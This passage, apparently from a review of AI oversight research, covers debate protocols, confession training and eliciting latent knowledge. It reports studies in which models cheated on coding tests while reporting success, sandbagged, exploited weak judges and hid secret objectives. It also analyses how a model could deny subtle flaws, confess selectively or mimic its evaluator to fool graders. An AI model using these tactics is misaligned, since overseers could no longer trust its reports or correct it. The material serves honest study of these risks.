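The method also requires the first model to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every part of the code works. And both debaters have to predict human judgments very accurately.

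### Pricing a flaw instead of finding it

The 2025 protocol returns to splitting claims into smaller ones. One model, the prover, answers and argues. Its opponent, the estimator, only states probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
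2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the current claim comes out true.
4. The prover gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
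5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose a false conclusion rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can call the conclusion false and give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. These statements are consistent, because exactly one subclaim is false. Now let the prover pick a subclaim, say that 90 percent is too low, and have a person check it. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. On average it gains

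0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator has protected itself without locating the flaw. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator still assigns each a 90 percent probability, the prover gains 0.1 every time.

The theorem uses a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is, explained below, and the number of levels d into which the prover can divide the question. If the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable enough, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

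(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn at least 0.0039, and one that is right 90 percent of the time earns at most 0.0035 + η. Truth is therefore certain to pay more only if η is below about 0.0004.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only when q, the number of subclaims, is small. The limit on the estimator's size contains the factor q × 2^(3q)/η², whose numerator is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody could do in practice. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find one.

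### When an argument is stable

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, regardless of how the errors are related.

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. For the claim to be false, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If there is a probability of 4ε that a quarter of them, picked at random, are wrong, then each favourable study is wrong with probability ε. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

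A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims is more fragile. If exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 0.1 probability of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. ρ cannot exceed the number of subclaims, because the conclusion is wrong only if some subclaim is. At that limit, the guaranteed reward is no better than with random challenges. The protocol therefore helps most when many pieces of evidence overlap, which is roughly what Barnes and Christiano meant by a robust argument.

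A program that works only if every function works is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if no single test is convincing. Mathematical proofs are fragile too, and they suggest writing these in a form that a computer can check.

A prover that knows the right answer can still lose if it has only fragile arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, since the estimator can still defeat false arguments. The error is more worrying for honest reporting, because it can give the prover a reason to report what the estimator finds likely instead of what the prover believes. If the estimator gives the true answer a probability of 30 percent and the prover can't profit from that mistake in later rounds, the prover earns more from the initial reward by giving the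 other answer.

An earlier preprint defined the stability condition with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

### Paying a single model

A scoring rule can sometimes replace the opponent. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) considers a powerful prover that acts to maximize its payment and a weak verifier that can't check its answers. The main example is counting how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula.

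The same idea applies to a program with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. The programmer asks a model how many of them make the program fail, tests one at random, and rewards the model according to the Brier score, treating its answer divided by 1,048,576 as its stated probability that the program will fail the test. The real probability is the true number of failures divided by 1,048,576, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states the true number. The programmer needs to run only one test and never has to confirm the count.

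But the incentive is extremely weak. If exactly one combination fails, the programmer's code is faulty, yet a model that reports no failures lowers its expected payment by less than a trillionth of the maximum. The model might also have to work through a million cases to learn the right number, and if it had to pay for that computation, it would do better to guess. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming a prover with unlimited computation. They add that the prover needs only enough power to solve the counting problem itself, but no known practical method can do that for large formulas.

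Later researchers developed rational arguments, which assume a prover with limited computation and aim for a noticeable reward gap, meaning that the prover loses a meaningful share of its payment if it gives wrong answers. In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro give a version for any polynomial-time computation. The prover's work is proportional to T log T for a computation of T steps, and the verifier doesn't have to read the whole input. They also show that short rational proofs with a noticeable reward gap are impossible for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For these problems, they use cryptographic assumptions and reward the prover for knowing a solution.

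These schemes need an exact definition of the computation, whereas the debate protocols allow steps that depend on human judgment. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the main theorems about single provers fail when a computation can consult a black box such as a human judge, which is why they have two models compete. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for such computations, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

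### Debates in practice

Most experiments use simpler debates, in which language models argue in ordinary text and a person or a weaker model decides. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the earlier results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A debater can expose a lie about such a text by pointing to the right passage, so we learn little from this success about arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

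Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. For a given difference in ability, measured with Elo ratings as in chess, debate succeeded most often. But all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

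Training models to debate has had mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges became more accurate when models had trained by debating copies of themselves. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 experiment provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI model's feedback. Both findings can be true, because debate can reduce hacking without eliminating it. Researchers can tell when a judge has been fooled about a mathematical problem because the answer is known, but the programmer had no way to tell.

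It is also unclear which judges benefit from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a weak judge rewards a stronger model's answer more accurately after reading a critic's argument than after a consultancy or seeing the answer alone, and its title indicates that it does. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* seems to conflict with this. The experiments may measure different things, since an argument could help a judge reach a better first verdict without leading it to correct a verdict it has already given. If only people reliably correct themselves, debate training will be expensive, because people will have to judge every debate.

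The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow human judgments to vary at random but otherwise treat them as correct. Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic errors, and that a varied jury might reduce this risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests panels of judges that differ in size, variety and how they combine their votes. A larger panel will help only if its members make different mistakes. Copies of one model would probably share the same weaknesses, as would programmers who all want the code to be correct.

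## Confessions: rewarding a model for admitting its faults

In debate, a second model looks for faults. A developer could instead ask the model that wrote the code, which may already have information about where it took shortcuts. But models don't reliably report their shortcuts unprompted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five recent models impossible coding tasks that included a contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those. When a model cheats to pass the tests and then writes "all tests pass", its report is still strictly true.

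A developer therefore has to ask a more pointed question and reward the model for answering it honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a way to do both. After the model answers a user, another message instructs it to write a confession. In this report, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports.

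### Two separate rewards

A second model grades the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is, and whether it covers the uncertainties. This grade affects the confession's reward, but nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. If a model tricks a test and admits doing so, it keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission.

Suppose a model gets one point for passing the tests and one for writing a confession that the grader accepts, and the grader always accepts a true admission. A model that cheated to pass gets two points if it confesses. If it denies cheating, it gets two points when the grader accepts the denial and one when the grader rejects it, so confessing is better if the denial has any chance of failing. Now suppose the developer takes back the point for passing whenever the developer learns of the cheating. Confessing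 then leaves one point, while a successful denial leaves two and a failed one leaves none. The model would score higher on average by denying if denials worked more than half the time.

The quality of the confession also has to have no effect on the reward for the answer. If a good confession raised that reward, a model might gain by breaking an instruction in an obvious way, because an obvious breach is easy to confess accurately.

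The rewards are separate, but one set of model weights produces both the answer and the confession. If training on answers teaches the model to hide faults, it could hide them in its confessions too. Training on confessions could also affect the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents this second effect by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its answer.

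### Why admitting a fault should be easier

The grader usually has no known correct answer to check a confession against. As OpenAI points out, a developer who knew for certain that the model had broken a rule could penalise the breach directly. The method therefore relies on the assumption that it is easier for the model to give a true account backed by evidence than to make up a false one that convinces the grader.

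*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task in which the model has to write a function and its reward depends on tests. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of finding a real solution and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests with a function that doesn't do its job. Cheating then earns more on average. But to confess honestly, the model only has to show how it fooled the tests, perhaps by pointing to a line that returns the expected output for one particular input. If a denial would fool the grader half the time, admitting the cheating earns more on average as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

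More generally, let f be the probability that the grader accepts a false denial and v the probability that it accepts an accurate admission. The model does better by admitting the fault when v > f. Even a poor grader can meet this condition. Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because the grader only has to check the fault the model names, instead of searching the whole answer for faults. They also expect the most flagrant and deliberate misconduct to be the easiest to prove.

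But f can be high too. Suppose the programmer's code contains a subtle flaw that the grader misses 98 percent of the time, and the grader fails to follow a correct explanation of it 10 percent of the time. Then f is 0.98 and v is 0.90, so the model earns more by denying a flaw it knows about. The assumption is most likely to hold for blatant cheating, which the programmer would have the best chance of catching without a confession.

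Falsely claiming "I followed every instruction" takes a model as little planning as telling a programmer that faulty code is fine. One reason to require evidence for each instruction is that a false claim is harder to sustain when the model must also give details that the grader can compare with the answer.

### A questionnaire for people who might lie

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) is the closest theoretical parallel. In its model, an official grants or refuses requests based on yes-or-no answers that nobody can verify. Honest applicants answer truthfully. Liars ignore their real circumstances and look for a set of answers the official will accept. They don't know which sets are acceptable, but they can notice patterns, for example that every successful applicant who answered no to the first question answered yes to the second.

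Suppose the official wants to accept scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about the three fields directly, a liar who notices links between pairs of answers will see that anyone who says no to one field must say yes to the other two, and can use this to succeed every time.

The official could instead ask about three books, each known only to people interested in a particular pair of fields. A scholar with two of the interests knows one book, a scholar with all three knows every book, and anyone else knows none. The acceptable responses are therefore one yes or three. Knowing the answer about one book now doesn't help predict the answer about any other single book. A liar who notices only links between pairs of answers has to guess among all eight possible responses, four of which are acceptable. The official can improve the test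 by adding four questions, each of which describes exactly one of the acceptable combinations of interests. The table shows how often a liar succeeds.

| Questions | Liar notices only answers that never vary | Liar notices links between two answers | Liar notices links among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three books | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Three books and four combinations | 3% | 33% | 100% |

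Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for liars of any fixed ability, the chance of success falls extremely fast towards zero as the number of acceptable profiles grows. With more profiles, the official can ask more questions without creating a pattern that these liars would notice. With 100 acceptable profiles and 30 such questions, at most 100 of about a billion possible sets of answers are acceptable, so a guess succeeds less than once in ten million tries. The only added burden on honest applicants is answering more questions. But the questions need careful design, since in one of the paper's examples an extra question raises a liar's chance of success from 75 to 80 percent.

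The result holds only if the liars' ability stays limited as the number of profiles grows. If there are n acceptable profiles, a liar who notices links among n answers always succeeds. Liars must also be unable to copy an accepted response or to work out from the questions what the official is looking for.

A trained model is unlikely to meet these conditions. It writes many confessions during training, and the reward reinforces the ones the grader accepts, which is close to letting the model copy them. The model can often infer what a grader will accept, and newer models will probably notice more complicated patterns. The grader also often doesn't know what an honest confession would contain, whereas the official knows exactly which answers an honest applicant would give.

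One advantage of confessions over the questionnaire is that they can give a model a reason to be honest. The questionnaire stops most liars, but an unsuitable applicant who answers honestly is certain to be refused, so even a tiny chance of success makes lying worthwhile. A model that admits a fault still earns the confession reward, so honesty can be its best choice even if lies often succeed.

### How often the model confessed

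OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets designed to provoke hallucinations, instruction violations, reward hacking and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. These datasets differed from the model's training data. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, not of the cases in which the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess one violation in ten if it broke its instructions 44 percent of the time, but four in ten if it broke them 11 percent of the time. OpenAI describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves, but the average alone doesn't establish this.

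Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that wrongly believes it followed its instructions, and says so, has made an honest report. Rewarding honesty won't correct such reports, although it may encourage the model to check its work. A confession won't tell a programmer about a fault in the code that the model hasn't noticed. It is also hard to be sure that a model was confused, since one that skilfully hid a fault would look much like one that had missed it.

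Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Another model judged whether each confession said the misconduct broke an instruction, only mentioned the misconduct, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before it, the model seldom claimed faults it didn't have. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

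The results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In the test, the model is told that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 percent. Most of the missed confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. A model that stops writing "I'm not sure" and starts writing "I failed" may just be checking its answer more carefully. The tests pressured the model to misbehave, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards, so there may have been few lies for the training to remove. More careful confessions would still be useful to the programmer.

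Developers can also look for misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor often did worse reading confessions than reading this reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a report on broken instructions doesn't quite cover. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

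### Practising on deliberate mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied models that did have a reason to conceal something. They paired each of 385 school-level questions with a correct answer and, separately, with a false one, then added a follow-up question about whether the answer was true. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate both the answers and honest replies to the follow-up, so the model learned to make some mistakes and then admit them. This method needs no grader, unlike OpenAI's.

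The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective and strict instructions to keep it secret. In one task, a tutor had to get a student to reveal an email address. When asked directly about hidden objectives, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of cases. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

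The effect depended on the model making deliberate mistakes itself. When the researchers trained it only to admit false answers they had placed in the conversation, it did not reveal any details of its hidden objectives. Their explanation is that practising false answers makes the model less truthful, which gives the training on admissions something to correct. Training only on the false answers cut the model's accuracy in saying whether its answers were true from 99 to 72 percent. If this explanation is right, confession training will improve honesty most in situations where the model would otherwise have lied.

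Another variation separated honesty from truth by using very hard questions that the model always got wrong. It usually gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. The researchers trained one version of the model to say, correctly, that this answer was false, and another to insist that it was true. The first version became only slightly more honest about hidden objectives. The second improved considerably, though less than in the original experiment. In this case, training a model to say what it apparently believed made it more honest elsewhere than training it to say what was true.

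If the grader is right about a fault but the model sincerely disagrees, rewarding agreement teaches the model to report the grader's view instead of its own. That confession becomes more accurate, but the model may become less honest in its other confessions, which would make them less useful.

Some of the model's admissions in the main result may show disobedience rather than honesty. The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, so it could reveal them by repeating text that it had been ordered to keep secret. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When the developer's and the user's instructions conflicted, it followed the developer's 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this alternative explanation, and add that their results may not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training and might be unable to describe.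 The model also pursued its hidden objectives as successfully after the training as before it.

### False confessions

A model may also confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B claimed these traits in 31 of 160 answers, compared with one and four for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may have been accurate, because language models do invent citations without being trained to. Even so, they would mislead an investigator looking for a trait that someone had deliberately trained into the model.

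False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models on the outputs of teachers, most of which had an implanted quirk. The students' confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One student trained on a harmless teacher's outputs had no quirk to confess, but it still produced a specific and sinister account of its goals, with details that came largely from the question. A plausible, detailed confession is therefore weak evidence unless the investigator knows how a harmless model responds to the same question.

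The number of confessions also depends on how a confession is defined, and a looser definition would make the same model look more forthcoming. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response contained inaccuracies or left out key facts. If a model defends the response as consistent with its policies, the paper counts this as no confession. It puts refusals to discuss the matter in a separate category.

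A confession reward might encourage false admissions if its grader tended to rate admissions as more accurate than denials. OpenAI's grader is supposed to mark an invented fault as inaccurate, and Barak and colleagues' comparison shows little change when the model had behaved well. This is reassuring, but a grader that can't check an answer may also be unable to recognize an invented fault in it.

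### When the grader can be fooled

OpenAI tested the central assumption by deliberately using a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required number, whatever its real length. The first sentence, as printed, is labelled "(12)" but has 11 words.

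The model got better at fooling the grader about its answers during training, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. In its confession about the letter, it admitted that it had added the labels and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

The experiment shows that a weakness in the grader can corrupt the answers without corrupting the confessions. But these failures were unusually easy to verify once the model had named them, because even a grader that is bad at counting can check a single sentence. In the earlier notation, v was probably close to 1. A flaw that takes expert knowledge to understand would be a much harder test. Training a model on the same task without a confession reward would also be a useful comparison, because its confessions might improve anyway as it became familiar with the trick.

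A model might also confess selectively. If the grader would miss a serious fault, the model can admit two trivial ones, leave out the serious one and still get full marks for completeness. Barak and colleagues recognise a related limit, that a model may honestly answer whatever developers ask and reveal nothing about problems the developers didn't think of. A developer could give larger rewards for admitting more serious faults, but this would also increase the reward for inventing them.

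As models improve, they will probably get better at both explaining and hiding their faults. For faults that the grader can confirm once someone points them out, v may stay high enough for honesty to remain the better choice. For other faults, f can rise towards 1 as the model learns what the grader will believe. A model that could predict the grader perfectly could write whatever the grader would accept, without constructing a complicated lie. Its report would match its own beliefs only when the grader shared them.

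OpenAI hopes to make honest confession a general habit before that happens. Since the grader needs no answer key, developers can add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning instead of a few special tests that the model might learn to recognise. This would give the model far more practice at confessing honestly. But, as with the tied policies in Barzdukas and colleagues' model, a model that always confesses honestly gets the same reward as one that does so only when it expects a grader to check.

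## Questions whose answers the trainer cannot check

Confession training relies on the model also being honest about faults that no grader would notice. Researchers call the general problem of training a model to report what it believes about things its trainers can't observe "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of an imaginary vault.

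### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The owner can't follow complicated sequences of actions but can judge whether the predicted footage looks good, so the system searches for actions that lead to footage people would approve of.

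Some of these actions may fool the camera. A thief could leave with the diamond while the footage still shows it on its pedestal. To predict that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, because the footage depends on it. The system then contains the information the owner needs, even though the camera doesn't show it.

More cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches for good-looking footage might find ways around those too. Christiano and colleagues instead add a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner trains the reporter on situations that people fully understand, such as a vault operated by a weaker system whose tampering would be obvious.

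### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce a reporter that finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's model and puts it into words, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. It could also produce one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer, which they call a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term evaluation simulator, since the evaluator might not be a person.

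| Situation | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | Answer the owner believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | No | No | No |
| Theft with tampering nobody could notice | No | Yes | Yes |

Both reporters earn full reward in the first three situations. Training on the fourth would make things worse, because the owner would mark the honest answer as wrong. Even in simple situations, if people make mistakes that a model can predict, the simulator copies those mistakes and scores higher than the honest reporter.

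Christiano and colleagues considered collecting better answers by having the owner ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth, which the observers don't think to check. A reporter that simulates the observers now gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

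The owner could also use AI assistance, such as debate, to help people understand more. This makes the simulated evaluator more capable, but it may never catch up with the predictor, because some kinds of knowledge could be much easier to acquire by training a predictor than to explain to people. For example, a system might learn to predict how proteins fold without anyone learning why they fold that way.

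### When an honest answer takes less work

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers could still penalize some internal property, so that training favors the reporter with the smaller penalty.

One option is to penalise complexity, which should favour an honest reporter over an evaluation simulator until the predictor's model becomes too large. The simulator has to model how people reason about the whole vault, while the honest reporter only has to translate the concepts in the question. That translation can become more complicated as the predictor's model grows. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, for example, it might take a very long definition to say what counts as a person in that room. The simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, so beyond some point the simulator is simpler than the honest reporter.

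Developers could penalise computation time instead. A simulator has to reason from the evidence as a person would, even to answer one question, while an honest reporter may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. This advantage could last as models grow. But the lookup can be slow if the answer is spread across a model with ten trillion variables. And if the training questions are easy for people, simulating their reasoning takes a fixed amount of work however large the predictor becomes.

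Harder training questions would make simulation take more computation, but they help only if the honest reporter can answer them with little computation. An encrypted message that neither reporter can decipher gives the honest one no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would make the time penalty work, and they were more hopeful about this approach than about those they had considered earlier.

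A computation penalty also has to be the right size. In the following invented example, the trainer makes predictable mistakes on 2 percent of questions, and so marks the honest reporter wrong on them. A third reporter just answers "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond. Each reporter's total is the share of its answers marked wrong plus a penalty for each million steps of computation it uses, and training favours the reporter with the lowest total.

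| Reporter | Marked wrong | Million steps per answer | Total, penalty 0.001 | Total, penalty 0.01 | Total, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the footage | 10% | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.110 |
| Honest | 2% | 1 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Evaluation simulator | 0% | 5 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

The honest reporter wins only with the middle penalty. A smaller penalty doesn't offset the trainer's mistakes, and a larger one favours a reporter that hardly thinks about the question. If the predictor's model grew until an honest answer took six million steps, the simulator would beat the honest reporter under every penalty.

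Limited computation can therefore help honesty when the model has already worked out its belief and would need extra computation to predict the evaluator. It harms honesty when the belief is hard to put into human terms and the evaluator is easy to predict. It could help or harm honesty on the programmer's question, because a model that has traced a fault in the code already has its answer, but predicting that a hopeful programmer will accept "yes" takes almost no computation.

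### Timing and consistency

Christiano and colleagues also tried to use the order in which the predictor works things out. A thief might cover the camera with a fake picture that tears a day later. An honest reporter can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will see the tear. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's work it needs.

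This fails with a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the thief still may or may not take it. An honest reporter has to wait until it can establish the truth, so it finishes after a reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe.

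The trainer can also compare answers across situations. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but people can see the tampering in only one. A simulator reports tampering in that one alone, which looks suspicious. To avoid this, it has to make each answer consistent with many others that it may not have seen, while an honest reporter doesn't need to make this effort. Liars with limited reasoning face the same difficulty when someone asks follow-up questions.

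A simulator only has to look consistent under checks that people can apply, and it may be able to do that with little computation. Christiano and colleagues expect that it can, but call their argument "very far from watertight". Checks in current research are much simpler. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. A simulator would pass this check as easily as an honest model if the evaluator it simulates never accepts two incompatible answers.

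These counterexamples describe possible systems, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely those systems are, so the counterexamples don't show that simple training on easy questions will fail in practice. The researchers want a method that works whatever training produces inside the model, because one that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones before anyone has a replacement. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a method that works in the worst case exists at perhaps 50 percent.

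### The 2026 theorems

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show which variables affect which others, what an agent sees when it makes a decision, and what its reward depends on. In one example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements but have no record of sunshine. They can reward correct answers about temperature, but the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. The system may still be able to infer whether it did from the measurements.

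An answer is honest under their definition if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. Let Y be the variable in question and let x be what the agent observes. The answer a is honest if, for every other value b,

Pr(Y = a | x) ≥ Pr(Y = b | x),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An agent is honest only if all its answers are. It is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible average reward in every version of the environment under consideration.

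Friedl and colleagues' first theorem concerns mistakes in the feedback. Suppose graders wrongly pass 80 percent of faulty programs that have thorough comments, but otherwise grade correctly. A model that finds a fault in such a program is rewarded 20 percent of the time for answering "faulty" and 80 percent of the time for answering "correct", so it must answer "correct" to maximise its reward. If graders instead made mistakes at random on 20 percent of all programs, the honest answer would be rewarded 80 percent of the time and would still be best. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes of the first kind learnable, and prove that if the evaluator makes any during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

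"Dishonest" here can mean wrong about a single type of question. An agent that misreports only faulty programs that have thorough comments meets the definition, so the theorem doesn't show that learnable mistakes make a model dishonest in general.

The proof also requires the agent to know that the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues get this from a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that does well under every shift in its environment must have an accurate causal model of that environment. An agent that has done well only on its training questions may not have such a model. It could believe, for example, that programs with thorough comments are usually sound, and then it would honestly report a false belief. *Truthful AI* described a similar risk.

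The second theorem applies when the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training questions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the most likely answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Their best behaviour is identical throughout training but differs where the evaluator is wrong.

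The theorem depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the capable agents. Under this assumption, training *may* produce the simulator if the simulator is one of those agents. The theorem gives no probability of this. The abstract doesn't mention indifference and makes a stronger claim, that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent.

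Real training may favor some reporters over others, since neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. The penalties on complexity and computation are attempts to make training favor the honest reporter. The theorem doesn't rule out that these attempts could work, but it does mean that a developer can't tell from perfect scores on checkable questions whether they did. Examining the model's internals can provide other evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, for instance, small classifiers trained on internal activations usually recovered the right answer from models that had learned to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

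### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models of the world. A mistake counts as learnable if the agent's observations make it predictable in principle, even if predicting it would take an impossible amount of calculation. The theorems therefore provide little information about agents with limited reasoning. A model that can't find the pattern in its graders' mistakes may do best by reporting what it believes, and could lose this reason for honesty as it improves. But some patterns, such as graders favoring answers they agree with, take very little reasoning to find.

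They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside the mismatch that Christiano and colleagues consider the core of the problem, in which people think about diamonds but the predictor may represent the world in terms of atoms. If nothing in a model's representation of the world corresponds to the question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. The first theorem also covers only settings in which the agent's answer affects only its reward, which excludes forecasts that people act on.

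### Tests of whether honesty carries over

Researchers need experiments to find out whether training favours the honest reporter in practice. They can train a model on questions that are easy to check and test it on different ones, but they must still know the answers to the test questions to score the model.

The confession experiment by Li and colleagues is encouraging because practice on two-turn exchanges about school-level facts carried over to tasks of 20 to 150 turns. But the effect was strongest when the researchers asked directly about hidden objectives and weakest when they asked whether the model had done anything harmful. Some of the objectives, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful or unsafe. If so, its honesty carried over less well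 to questions where it had learned that people wouldn't like the answer.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to much harder material. They compared this method with ones that use no correct answers.

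One task was to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers added a line saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, every method became less accurate, most by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually changed it by less than 2. The researchers think the agreement did more damage because it stands out more to the model.

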